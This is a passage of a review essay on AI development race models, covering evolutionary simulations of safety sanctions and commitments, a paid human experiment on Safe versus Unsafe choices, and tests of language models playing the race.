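The paper also models races with more than two developers. The lower boundary stays at 33%, but the upper one rises to 1 − 1/(*NHs*), where *N* is the number of developers and *H* is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*. With *s* = 1.5, it is 78% for two developers, 88% for three and 94% for five. One Unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from all the Safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. Researchers disagree about whether more competitors make a race safer, and this result matches Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' conclusion that they make it more dangerous.

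Sharing the risk has surprisingly little effect in a short race. The paper tests a version in which an Unsafe developer's disaster also destroys some or all of a Safe rival's earnings, and the boundaries stay the same. The Safe rival was already losing the race and earning only 0.6 per round, so it had almost nothing to lose. A catastrophe that harmed the Safe rival by more than its earnings from the race would matter more, but the model cannot represent one.

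### When some developers have more rivals than others

In the models so far, every developer is equally likely to race every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* drops that assumption and uses true agent-based simulation, placing up to 1,024 developers on a network. Each developer races its neighbours, adds up its payoffs and may copy a neighbour that has earned more. The researchers varied the disaster risk from 0 to 100%, the Unsafe speed from 1 to 5 and the shape of the network.

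On a grid where everyone has four neighbours, the results were almost the same as in the original model. They changed on scale-free networks, where most developers have few connections and a few hubs have many. In short races on these networks, Safe behaviour survived at much lower levels of disaster risk, so the dilemma zone shrank but did not disappear. The effect was stronger when a developer's neighbours tended to be connected to each other.

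The payoffs suggest why hubs matter. At a disaster risk of 60%, a hub with 20 neighbours earns 1,020 per round if it and all its neighbours play Safe. If the hub switches to Unsafe, it earns about 1,219 until its neighbours copy it, and then 616. Once the neighbours have copied their hub, a Safe hub therefore earns more than an Unsafe one.

This explanation depends on hubs earning more because they take part in more races. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, the benefit of the unequal network nearly vanished. To apply the result to real companies, we would therefore need evidence that the best-connected ones earn more in total and that others copy them. A company that sells in many markets might fit that description, but one that faces many rivals in a single market might earn less.

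The researchers also made some developers play Safe permanently, starting with the hubs, the developers with the most connections. In the dilemma zone of a short race, Unsafe behaviour fell sharply as the hubs became Safe. It fell further when the best-connected of the remaining developers followed, and then levelled off. In the innovation zone, the same policy reduced Unsafe behaviour more gradually. Giving the permanently Safe developers extra money or speed did not make up for having too few of them.

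In long races, a single permanently Safe developer in the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, was enough to make everyone play Safe in most runs, even in some cases where the developers would have earned more by playing Unsafe. For example, with a 10% disaster risk and a 60% chance of being found out, the payoff formulas give an average of about 1.15 per round if everyone plays Unsafe and 1.0 if everyone plays Safe, so the developers lose about 13% of their earnings by playing Safe. Unequal networks also sometimes increased Unsafe behaviour in long races, even where developers would have earned more if they all played Safe.

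### Sanctions and rewards

Developers might also put pressure on each other directly. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) returns to the equally connected population and adds developers that play Safe and punish Unsafe rivals. A developer could punish a rival by reporting misconduct or refusing to share research. In the model, punishment slows down both the rival and the punisher.

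Suppose that punishing slows the punisher as much as it slows the rival. If each loses one step per round, the punisher stops and the Unsafe rival continues at half a step per round. Under the paper's payoffs, punishers are then risk-dominant over Unsafe developers when the disaster risk is above about 60%, compared with 78% for Safe developers that don't punish. If each loses 1.5 steps per round, neither finishes, and the threshold drops to 33%, so punishers are risk-dominant throughout the dilemma zone.

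Under the weaker of these sanctions, the Unsafe developer still wins the whole prize, but it takes about 198 rounds instead of 67, so the prize is worth only a third as much per round. A developer that cared about winning but not about how long it took would have no reason to change its behaviour.

Punishment doesn't prevent Unsafe behaviour permanently either. Once everyone plays Safe, punishers have nobody to punish and earn the same as Safe developers that never punish. The non-punishing Safe developers can then become common by chance, which allows Unsafe developers to take over again. The population cycles between the three strategies.

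Punishment creates a different problem when it slows the rival much more than the punisher. A punisher that gives up 0.3 steps of speed to take a full step from its rival moves at 0.7 to the rival's 0.5 and wins the race. Punishers can then drive out Unsafe developers even in the innovation zone. At a disaster risk of 20%, this switch lowers a population's earnings from 61.6 to 51 per round. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

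Rewards avoid that problem. In this version, some Safe developers help other Safe ones go faster, for example by sharing staff or knowledge. If the help speeds up the recipient by 3 steps and slows the giver by 1.5, the reward strategy is risk-dominant over Unsafe when the disaster risk is above about 44%. But with these figures, two Safe developers who help each other reach a speed of 2.5, well above the Unsafe speed of 1.5. When helping slows the giver as much as it speeds up the recipient, rewards don't lower the threshold.

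Rewards also have a free-rider problem. A developer that accepts help and gives none always earns more than one that helps, so helpers remain rare. They can still end the dominance of Unsafe developers before Safe developers who don't help replace the helpers. In the dilemma zone, punishment reduced Unsafe behaviour at least as well as rewards did, except where helping greatly lowered the helper's payoff but raised the recipient's by much more. When both strategies were available, punishers displaced helpers.

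Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how large the risk is, and strong sanctions for technologies with a high known risk, such as new aircraft and medical products. The risk is unknown for a developer with two unexplained test results. By their argument, helping it investigate them would be a safer policy than penalizing it for releasing early, as long as the main concern is to avoid slowing down a harmless model.

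### Voluntary commitments

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a regulator might not need to know the risk if developers could choose whether to be bound by a safety commitment. Before a race, each pair of developers may agree to play Safe. If one then breaks the agreement, the other developer or an outside institution can punish it. A developer that refuses to sign can play Unsafe without penalty.

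Each developer follows one of five strategies. Two refuse to sign, and of these one always plays Safe and the other always plays Unsafe. The other three sign. One keeps its promise but never punishes, another keeps its promise and punishes cheats, and the last cheats. The two that keep their promises play Safe with a partner that has also signed and Unsafe with one that refuses.

This response gives developers a reason to sign when acting safely earns more. At a disaster risk of 60%, two developers that sign and keep their word earn 51 each, minus the small cost of making the agreement. A developer that refuses meets an Unsafe rival, and both earn 30.8. At a disaster risk of 20%, two that refuse earn 61.6 each and two that sign earn about 51 each. Signing therefore spreads at the higher risk and refusing at the lower, without anyone telling the developers which zone they are in.

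In the simulations, openly Unsafe developers accordingly dominated when the risk was low, and developers that signed and punished cheats dominated in the lower part of the dilemma zone. At higher risks, developers that played Safe without signing dominated. Commitments led to less Unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone than punishing all Unsafe behaviour did, and they avoided the over-regulation it caused in the innovation zone. These results held across a wide range of values for the cost and strength of punishment and for the intensity of selection.

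Commitments work less well when punishment is inefficient. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as it slows the cheat, some developers that sign and then play Unsafe can survive. Even then, commitments lead to less Unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone than punishment alone. Han and colleagues found a similar pattern with an outside institution, which loses no speed by punishing. When its sanction took away half a step per round instead of a full step, commitments did less to reduce Unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone.

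The model also assumes that a developer can see in the next round whether its partner has cheated, whereas Fudenberg and Koh allow for companies that hide their progress.

A more serious limit is that developers decide whether to sign based on their own payoffs. In the model this works out well for all of them because a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If most of the damage fell on the public, both developers could still be better off refusing to sign, even with a 20% chance of disaster. Letting developers choose prevents over-regulation in the model, but here it would also let them impose the risk on everyone else.

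The paper contrasts AI developers with vaccine companies, which must show evidence of safety because they can't collect their prize until the authorities approve the product. An AI developer can in most cases deploy its system and collect the prize without approval. Han and colleagues suggest extending the model so that the prize, which is the dominant payoff in a short race, depends on past safety.

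### Models with revenue, computing power and regulators

Few agent-based models from 2025 and 2026 simulate separate AI firms with their own revenue, computing power and regulators. Most recent work with these features uses equations to model a few typical players, or treats developers and regulators as populations that copy successful behaviour.

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) takes the second approach. It models users, developers and regulators together, and leaves network and agent-based versions to future research. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds commentators who can investigate developers or watch over regulators. It builds on an earlier result that regulation is effective and development is safe only if users' trust depends on how well regulators do their job. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users meet the same AI company repeatedly and show trust by checking its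 product less often, so the model can represent companies that gradually shift more risk onto their users.

Models based on firms' profits include more of the market. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a provider sells access to its AI to other companies, which bear costs if it is unsafe. The provider can therefore charge more for a safer model, and competition between its customers generally increases investment in safety, whereas competition in the race models reduces it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer, the specialists that adapt its technology, and a regulator that sets a minimum level of safety investment. In this model, a weak minimum can make matters worse.

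A RAND model of competition over artificial general intelligence tracks the gaps between a leading and a following economy in technology, deployment and hardware capacity. In the model, better technology leads to wider use, which improves the technology and pays for more infrastructure. The researchers ran it many times with randomly varied inputs. Because its competitors are two whole economies, it can't show how individual companies decide when to release an AI model.

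*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the current industry most closely. Three labs compete for commercial leadership and share the risk of catastrophe. In an illustrative calculation, they get through the period of rapid AI progress in 18 months when they race, and in 69 months under a common rule on how much they devote to research. Each lab races harder when there are more of them. If all the labs published their discoveries immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace, since none could get ahead. Gan also considers the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before from going faster.

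Gan also finds that restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. In the network simulations, by contrast, one permanently Safe hub could change the behaviour of a whole population in a long race, because the other developers copied successful neighbours. Gan's labs respond to their own incentives, which one lab's restraint does little to change. Whether a leading company can slow an industry by example therefore depends heavily on which behaviour is more realistic.

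### From copying to deliberate decisions

Companies do copy each other by hiring a rival's staff and adopting its release practices, and investors compare them with whichever is growing fastest. *Media and responsible AI governance* defends evolutionary models as resting on widely accepted theories of how people and self-interested organisations behave. These models are most convincing for an industry with many small developers, where practices spread and unsuccessful companies disappear. They are less convincing at the frontier, where a handful of companies make a few large decisions and executives try to anticipate what their rivals will do.

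The 78% boundary is for a large population, and changing the population size alone moves it. Under the paper's formulas, it rises to about 84% with five developers racing in pairs, and above 99% with only two. Two developers that copy each other can compare only the winner with the loser, so the Unsafe winner looks more successful even if both would have earned more by playing Safe.

Executives who deliberate could do better than developers that only copy past success. At a disaster risk of 70%, copying leads a large population to Unsafe. But two developers that both play Safe earn 51 each, and one that switched to Unsafe would earn only 45.7, so mutual safety is a Nash equilibrium. An executive who understood the payoffs would play Safe if the rival was at least 81% likely to do the same. An agreement or a credible announcement might create that high level of trust, but developers that only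 copy can't use either.

They could also do worse. At a disaster risk of 90%, copying favours Safe, but mutual Unsafe is still an equilibrium. Two executives who were each convinced that the other would rush could both rush and earn 7.7, even though each would prefer Safe given only about a 17% chance that the other would play Safe too. In the copying model, random switches eventually move a population out of this equilibrium, but a few companies may not get that many chances.

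Developers in these models also have unusually good information when they copy each other. They compare average payoffs that already include the risk of disaster, as if they had watched a great many races, whereas real companies see only a few launches. At a disaster risk of 60%, an Unsafe launch still succeeds 40% of the time, and a rival that saw only the success would conclude that skipping precautions works. Companies could therefore copy a rival that was merely lucky, and Unsafe practices might spread even in the compliance zone. If a catastrophe ended the industry, there would be no later races in which to learn from the mistake.

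Fernández Domingos and Han fitted an evolutionary model to people's choices in their experiment. The model matched the data best with an intensity of selection of only 0.01 and frequent random switches, meaning that payoffs only weakly influenced which strategy spread. The researchers also added a strategy that begins with Unsafe and then copies the rival. Under strong selection, this strategy did best at a maximum risk of 60%, while always playing Unsafe did best at 10% and the conditional strategy that begins with Safe did best at 90%. Most of the policy simulations described above leave out conditional strategies of this kind.

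## Laboratory experiments with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han replaced the simulated developers with people who had money at stake. The title of their paper says that falling behind drives unsafe development, but their data better support the claim that people take more risks after an opponent has done so.

### Rules and participants

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and matched them anonymously in pairs. Each participant represented a company in a race for "technological supremacy". The written instructions did not mention AI. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Each round's payoffs were the same as in the simulations: 1 each if both chose Safe, 2 each if both chose Unsafe, and, if their choices differed, 2.4 for the player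 who chose Unsafe and 0.6 for the other. After each round, the players saw both players' choices, earnings, risk and progress.

Each race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, it ended with probability 0.2, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The expected length was nine rounds, although the instructions mistakenly gave it as ten, and the actual average was 9.6. The player who had moved further won a 100-point prize, and tied players got 50 points each.

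Choosing Unsafe also risked a setback, in which a player lost everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. If the maximum was 60%, a player who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 20% chance of a setback. Only players who won or tied could suffer one, so a losing player kept the earnings from each round, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

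Participants received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of £2 for every 100 points, so the prize was worth as much as the basic fee. To measure their general willingness to take risks, they also chose one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70.

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 completed the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time at some stage, and 27 failed a comprehension test. The main statistical analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people in 172 pairs.

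### What each choice was worth

Suppose a race lasts nine rounds. If both players always choose Safe, each earns 9 points from the rounds and 50 from the prize, for a total of 59. If both always choose Unsafe, each earns 18 points from the rounds and 50 from the prize, but may lose all 68. With a maximum risk of 60%, each has a 40% chance of keeping those points, so the expected payoff is 27.2 points each.

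A player can also win with a single Unsafe move. Against an opponent who always chooses Safe, they earn 2.4 in that round, a total of 8 in the other rounds and the whole prize, for a total of 110.4. Their risk of a setback is a ninth of the maximum, so if the maximum is 60%, they expect to earn 110.4 × (1 − 0.6/9), or about 103. Fernández Domingos and Han give the formulas for players who never change their move. The figures for a single Unsafe move are not in their paper but follow from the rules.

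| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | One Unsafe move against always Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 109.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 103.0 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 99.4 |

Deviating with one Unsafe move therefore raises a player's expected payoff at every risk level if the opponent doesn't respond, because being half a step ahead is enough to win the whole prize. A second Unsafe move adds risk but barely improves the player's position. It lowers the expected payoff to about 97 when the maximum risk is 60% and makes almost no difference when it is 10%.

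The opponent has just as strong a reason to respond. They finish with 8.6 points if they keep choosing Safe, but a single Unsafe move restores the tie and gives each player an expected 54 to 59 points, depending on the maximum risk. A player who cares only about money would therefore often match an opponent's Unsafe move, even without any wish to punish them or any particular fear of losing.

When the maximum risk is 10%, two players who always choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who always choose Safe. Mutual safety is more profitable only when the maximum risk is above about 13%. If players had to pick one move for the whole race, the 60% and 90% versions would be assurance games, because always choosing Safe would be the best reply to an opponent who did the same. But players can choose Unsafe just once, which makes mutual safety much harder to sustain.

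### The planned tests

Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% versions. In a second planned test, they expected participants' choice of gamble to predict how often those participants chose Unsafe, especially at the higher risk, but it did not.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% version and 56.4% in the 90% version. These figures are consistent with a true difference of up to about six percentage points in either direction, so the experiment can rule out a large effect but not a modest one. The similarity is still surprising, because a winner who chose Unsafe at the average rate had about a one-in-three chance of losing everything in the 60% version and about one in two in the 90% version.

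The researchers added the 10% version after participants had not behaved as the original model predicted. In that version, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, and the difference from each of the other two versions was statistically significant in simple tests. (One figure caption reverses the direction of this difference.) But those tests treat the two players in a pair as independent, although each could react to the other. In the main regression, which allows for this and adjusts for age, sex, nationality and choice of gamble, the three risk levels did not differ significantly.

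The versions also ran at different times: the 60% version in June and July 2024, the 90% version between August and October 2024, and the 10% version between November 2024 and July 2025. The researchers therefore could not assign participants to versions at random, and the groups differed. South Africans made up 69% of the analysed participants in the 10% version, 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. The regression adjusts for nationality, but other differences may remain. Overall, the experiment provides little evidence of how strongly people respond to the level of risk.

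### Responding to an opponent's move

In Fernández Domingos and Han's unplanned analyses, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was whether the opponent had played Unsafe in the previous round. Its coefficient was 0.640 (*p* = 0.001) in the full regression and 0.607 (*p* = 0.002) when the regression also included the player's own first move. The first coefficient multiplies the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.9, which would raise a 50% chance to 65%.

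That figure applies only to players who had chosen Safe in the previous round, but the other coefficients can be combined to cover the remaining cases. Suppose players in an average race position choose Unsafe 50% of the time after both players chose Safe. The regression then implies a rate of 65% after only the opponent chose Unsafe, 46% after only the player did, and 70% after both did. The rate is highest after both chose Unsafe, even though neither player had just lost ground. This fits matching the opponent's risks better than a fear of falling behind.

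The effect is less secure than its small *p*-values suggest. The regression that the researchers had planned for testing risk preferences allows each pair its own underlying tendency to choose Unsafe, and in it the coefficient for the opponent's last move is only 0.282 (*p* = 0.057). The two analyses can differ because the players in a pair influence each other. Suppose Ana usually chooses Unsafe whatever Ben does, and Ben copies her. Ben's Unsafe moves will then predict Ana's, even though she is ignoring him. At least one player must be reacting to produce this pattern, but the main regression could overstate how many people react.

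The second round is a cleaner test. The researchers matched players at random, so Ben's first move can't depend on Ana's habits. If players chose Unsafe more often in the second round after an opponent's Unsafe first move, that would be good evidence that the opponent's move caused the change. But the published regressions combine the second round with all the later ones.

Even a clean test would leave it unclear why a player matched an opponent's Unsafe move. The player might want to win back a share of the prize or punish the opponent, or might see the opponent's choice as making Unsafe acceptable. The researchers asked participants afterwards whether the opponent's choices had affected their own, but the dataset they plan to publish leaves out the written answers. The motive matters for release decisions. If developers match rivals to protect their market share, a credible promise by one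 to wait could slow the others down. If they take a rival's launch as a sign that the risk is acceptable, evidence about the risk might slow them more than a promise would.

### Does falling behind make people less careful?

The effect of race position is weaker and depends on the player's last move. In the regression without the player's first move, the coefficient for each step of lead is −0.238. Players who are ahead therefore choose Unsafe less often, but the result is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.113). With the first move included, the coefficient is −0.296 and is just significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.048). At this estimate, being one step behind would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%.

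Both coefficients describe only what players did after a round in which both had chosen Safe. Adding the regression's interaction terms gives the effect of position in all four cases:

| Last moves (player, opponent) | Effect of each step of lead, without the player's first move | Effect of each step of lead, with the player's first move |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, Safe | −0.238 | −0.296 |
| Safe, Unsafe | −0.037 | −0.078 |
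| Unsafe, Safe | +0.210 | +0.170 |
| Unsafe, Unsafe | +0.249 | +0.205 |

Negative numbers mean that players who are behind are more likely to choose Unsafe, and positive numbers mean that players who are ahead are more likely to. The sign changes after the player's own Unsafe move. Readers can't calculate the precision of these sums from the published table, so the positive values may be due to chance. But 58% of all choices were Unsafe, so the bottom two rows probably describe more of the race than the top two. In a simpler regression that assumes position has the same effect in all four cases, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often (0.106, *p* between 0.05 and 0.1).

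The title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, claims more than the analysis supports. The expected effect appears clearly in only one of the four cases, is significant in only one of the two full regressions, and comes from an unplanned analysis. "Drives" also implies causation, but Fernández Domingos and Han themselves warn against reading these associations as causal.

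The regressions may understate the effect. A player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the opponent, so players who like to choose Unsafe tend to lead. They may keep choosing it out of habit, which would make leading look like a cause of risk-taking and could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind. The negative coefficient grows when the regression includes the player's first move, a rough measure of this habit. Researchers could separate the effects of position and habit by giving randomly chosen players a head start.

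The rules also gave trailing players a reason to choose Unsafe that real developers may lack. Because only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, a player who was certain to lose could choose Unsafe at no risk and earn 2.4 points instead of 1 against a Safe opponent. A leader who did so would gain the same 1.4 points but risk losing the prize. In a real race, a company in second place can still face a lawsuit or lose customers if its rushed product fails.

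### Why winners chose Unsafe more often

Fernández Domingos and Han also report that winners tended to choose Unsafe more often than losers. This follows from the scoring. A player's total progress is the number of rounds plus half a step for each Unsafe move, and both players complete the same number of rounds, so unless they tie, the winner is always the one who chose Unsafe more often. The finding is therefore compatible with the idea that being behind encourages Unsafe choices.

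A trailing player can respond to falling behind by taking more risks and still lose. Suppose Ana chooses Unsafe in the first four rounds of a nine-round race while Ben chooses Safe, which leaves him two steps behind. Ben then chooses Unsafe in three of the last five rounds, while Ana chooses Safe in all five. Ana wins with four Unsafe moves to Ben's three, even though Ben took risks only when he was behind. Comparing winners with losers therefore can't show how position affects behaviour.

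The same arithmetic explains little about real developers. In this experiment, skipping precautions always brought a player closer to winning, but a developer that releases a faulty model may have to withdraw it and lose time.

### A model with four strategies

The evolutionary model that Fernández Domingos and Han fitted to these choices has four strategies. Always Safe and Always Unsafe never change their move. Conditionally Safe starts with Safe and Conditionally Antisocial Safe starts with Unsafe, and both then copy the opponent's last move. The researchers calculated the average payoff for each pairing, using 10,000 simulated races when a pairing included a conditional strategy.

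Always Safe is never an equilibrium in this model, because an opponent who starts with Unsafe and then copies its Safe moves wins the prize, as in the last column of the payoff table. When the maximum risk is 10% or 60%, the only equilibria consist of Always Unsafe and Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which behave identically against each other. When the maximum risk is 90%, Conditionally Safe is the only equilibrium.

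Conditionally Safe does well at high risk partly because a player who finishes behind can't suffer a setback. Against Always Unsafe, it chooses Safe once and then Unsafe, so it stays half a step behind and earns 0.6 + 8 × 2, or 16.6 points, over nine rounds. If it had matched the opponent from the start, it would have tied, and its expected score would have been only 6.8 points. A real company that loses the race could still suffer a setback if its product is also unsafe.

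This equilibrium also depends on the model limiting players to four strategies, which leave out others that people could think of. For example, a player facing Conditionally Safe could choose Unsafe only in the fifth round, when the race may end for the first time. If it ends there, which has a 20% chance, the player wins and expects about 87 points, even with a maximum risk of 90%. Otherwise, the opponent restores the tie in the next round and the player expects about 55. The average is about 61, compared with 59 for staying Safe throughout.

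The fit to the data is modest evidence for the model. When payoffs strongly affect which strategy spreads, the model predicts almost no Unsafe behaviour at a maximum risk of 90%, yet participants chose Unsafe more than half the time. The model matched the data more closely only when payoffs had a weak effect and agents often switched strategies at random. Since the researchers compared the model with only three medians, one for each risk level, other models might fit equally well. None of the four strategies responds to race position, so the model can't be used to test whether falling behind matters.

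### Earlier experiments on races and contests

Economists have studied similar behaviour in experiments on patent races, where companies invest in research until one of them reaches an invention. In most of these experiments, but not all, players who fell behind invested less.

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had 94 participants play 470 two-player races. The first to reach 16 points of knowledge won a prize of 20. In each round, a player could invest nothing, buy 1 point for 0.2 or buy 2 points for 0.8, and both received an extra point if both invested. The researchers gave some players a head start of 2 or 4 points and reversed the roles in the next race. In the longer races, players who were level invested an average of 1.65 points per round, leaders 1.47 and followers 0.84. The order was the same in shorter races. Players who started ahead won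 about 95% of the time.

Kassab and Xie tested a theory that a follower two or more points behind will give up, letting the leader slow down. Their followers invested less, as predicted, but many kept going. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, similarly found that stronger competition led companies at the same technological level to invest more and those behind to invest less, especially in short races. Earlier results were less clear. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, found that leaders invested no more than followers unless the followers were far behind.

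These findings may be consistent with the idea that trailing AI developers cut precautions. In a patent race, a follower has to pay for extra speed and may lose the money. In the AI race experiment, choosing Unsafe was faster and more profitable in each round, and it carried no risk for a player who lost anyway. A trailing company may therefore spend less on research that is unlikely to pay off but still release an existing model with fewer tests. An experiment would need to offer both options to show which one people prefer.

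Contest experiments give more direct evidence about risk-taking. According to the review by Fernández Domingos and Han, people often take more risks when they have little chance of winning or when more of the reward goes to the winner. But the effects depend on the rules, the players' gender and whether they won or lost before. A laboratory result about players who are behind may therefore not hold in a market with different rewards.

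Kassab and Xie review two other patent-race experiments that are relevant to release decisions. In Silipo's experiment, players could cooperate on research. Those who started level were more likely to do so, but they stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. If developers behave the same way, an agreement to wait may be most likely to break down just before a launch. In the other experiment, Breitmoser and colleagues found that changing a race's rewards and costs affected players less than theory predicted. Participants in the AI race experiment likewise responded weakly to the maximum risk, perhaps because they found the consequences hard to calculate.

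### When the risk falls on someone else

The main limit of the AI race experiment is that players risk only their own earnings. They can't cause a disaster that wipes out the opponent's earnings or hurts someone outside the game. Such harm is the main reason governments and the public worry about a dangerous release.

It is hard to predict how participants would behave if others could be hurt. Some might be more careful because they would feel guilty about harming a stranger, while others might take more risks because someone else would bear part of the harm. Players might also react differently to an opponent's Unsafe move if it endangered them directly, either becoming more anxious to win or deciding that a second danger would only make things worse. The share of Unsafe choices in the experiment therefore can't be used to estimate the share in a race with shared risk, or even to set an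 upper or lower limit on it.

Mathematical models suggest that the omission could be important. Gan's model of three competing labs separates two causes of excessive speed: the contest for commercial leadership, and the fact that each lab bears only part of the danger it creates. If racing at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, the contest accounts for about 65% of the extra risk compared with a common rule on research. If the chance is 25%, the contest accounts for about 44%. The rest, between about a third and just over half, comes from the second cause, which the experiment leaves out. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and don't measure how people behave.

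Researchers could test the effect with a small change to the rules. In one version, a setback would wipe out only the player's own earnings, as before. In a second, it would also wipe out the opponent's, and in a third, it would cancel a donation to charity. If they assigned participants to the versions at random and kept each player's expected loss the same, any difference in how often participants chose Unsafe would show how people respond to the harm they might cause others.

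Such an experiment would still involve individuals playing for a few pounds. In a company, engineers may raise concerns about a release, lawyers may block it and investors may demand it, and each may face different consequences if something goes wrong. Teams that had to agree on each move would resemble a company more closely than individuals do, especially if only some members received a bonus for winning.

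Few researchers have studied AI races with human participants. Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, which describes a project that began in 2023, states that nobody had previously used this kind of paid experiment to study AI risks. The project's plans also include tests of regulation, including safety agreements and rewards for good behaviour. These tests could show whether people keep a promise to play Safe when a single Unsafe move would win them the prize, something that had to be assumed in the simulations of voluntary commitments.

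## Language models playing the developers

Fernández Domingos and Han took more than a year to run three versions of their race with paid participants. Language models could play the same races much faster. According to the War on the Rocks essay on AI players, models can play hundreds of games in hours, while people need months to play dozens. Models also give researchers more control. People arrive with different backgrounds and moods, but a researcher can give a model the same background every time, change one sentence of its instructions and run the race again.

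That speed would make it easy to add the control condition that the human experiment lacked, a race without a rival. Comparing runs with and without a rival would show how much competitive pressure changes the model's choices. This would be evidence about people only if the model responded to a rival as people do, and few results so far suggest that it would.

### What a model player has to show

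In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Fernández Domingos, Han and colleagues propose checks to run before interpreting a model's moves. The software running the game must apply the rules correctly. The model must be able to recall those rules, keep track of the race and work out what its moves are worth. Its choices should also stay much the same when researchers reword the instructions without changing the game. They compare the model's moves with people's only after these checks.

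Earlier studies give reasons for caution about using language models to play the developers. One team repeated four experiments on people with language models in their place. The findings were broadly the same in three, but in the fourth the models' answers were unnaturally accurate. In tests of the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, changing the order of the action labels changed how often models chose each action.

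Even a language model that passed every check would be evidence only about the people it was compared with. If it perfectly reproduced the behaviour of Fernández Domingos and Han's participants, it could stand in for more such participants. It could not be assumed to stand in for a company, because nobody has comparable data on how companies make release decisions.

### Can the model follow the race?

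Pham and colleagues tested how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, understood the two-player race. They asked it 41 kinds of question and collected 685 answers.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Score a finished race | 53.3% |
| Work out the current state of the race | 37.0% |
| Work out how a move changes that state | 22.2% |
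| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model could state the rules but could rarely apply them over several steps. For example, it might state that Unsafe moves a company 1.5 steps but fail to work out that a company on 4 steps would then be on 5.5. Overall accuracy was 75.6% when the researchers included a verified calculation in the question, compared with 52.1% without it.

The software tells the model its current position before each move, so the model has the right position even if its own tracking is poor. But poor tracking still makes planning difficult. A single Unsafe move can win the whole prize, and a model that can't calculate expected payoffs can't weigh that gain against the added risk of a setback.

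The researchers then gave the model a card listing the immediate payoff, progress and risk for each combination of moves. It chose Unsafe 60.8% of the time with the card and 52.0% without it, although the confidence intervals overlap. Only 3.3% of first-round choices differed, but the gap grew as the races went on. The card didn't raise the model's average payoff, which was about 42 points with it and 43 without.

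The paper's main comparison uses seven models other than Qwen: two from OpenAI (GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano), three from Google (Gemini-3-Flash, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5). Pham and colleagues report no equivalent audit for any of them. These models may understand the race much better than Qwen does, but without the same test, readers cannot tell whether a cautious model understood the risk or just favoured an option labelled "Safe". The human participants did have to pass a comprehension test.

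### The same average can hide different behaviour

Each of the seven models played 30 two-player races against a copy of itself, ten at each level of maximum risk. The table compares the models with the human participants. The first column of figures covers the first five rounds. The others cover whole races, except that the human figures leave out the first round.

| Player | Unsafe in first five rounds | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
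|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Almost always | Not reported | Almost never |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| Humans | 56% | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 100% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
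| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 100% | 80.1% | 69.9% |

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%. If it also played Safe at 60%, its 33% average could come from always choosing Unsafe in a third of its races, rather than from taking an occasional risk in all of them. GPT-5-nano was cautious at every level. Making a rushed release worse for the developer could stop companies from rushing if they behaved like Opus, but would do very little if they behaved like GPT-5.4-nano.

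GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, so it is the best test of whether a model that matches the average also plays like people. Pham and colleagues used a program to group similar sequences of moves and positions without predefined strategies. It found eleven common patterns in the first five rounds and left 12.9% of the records ungrouped. Human records appeared in all eleven patterns. More than half of GPT-5.4-nano's records (52%) fit none of them, a higher share than for any other player, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three.

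All of Opus's records fell into two clusters, and the paper describes both as beginning with a round in which both players chose Safe. That is hard to reconcile with its finding that Opus almost always chose Unsafe when the risk was low, so the clusters should be read with some care.

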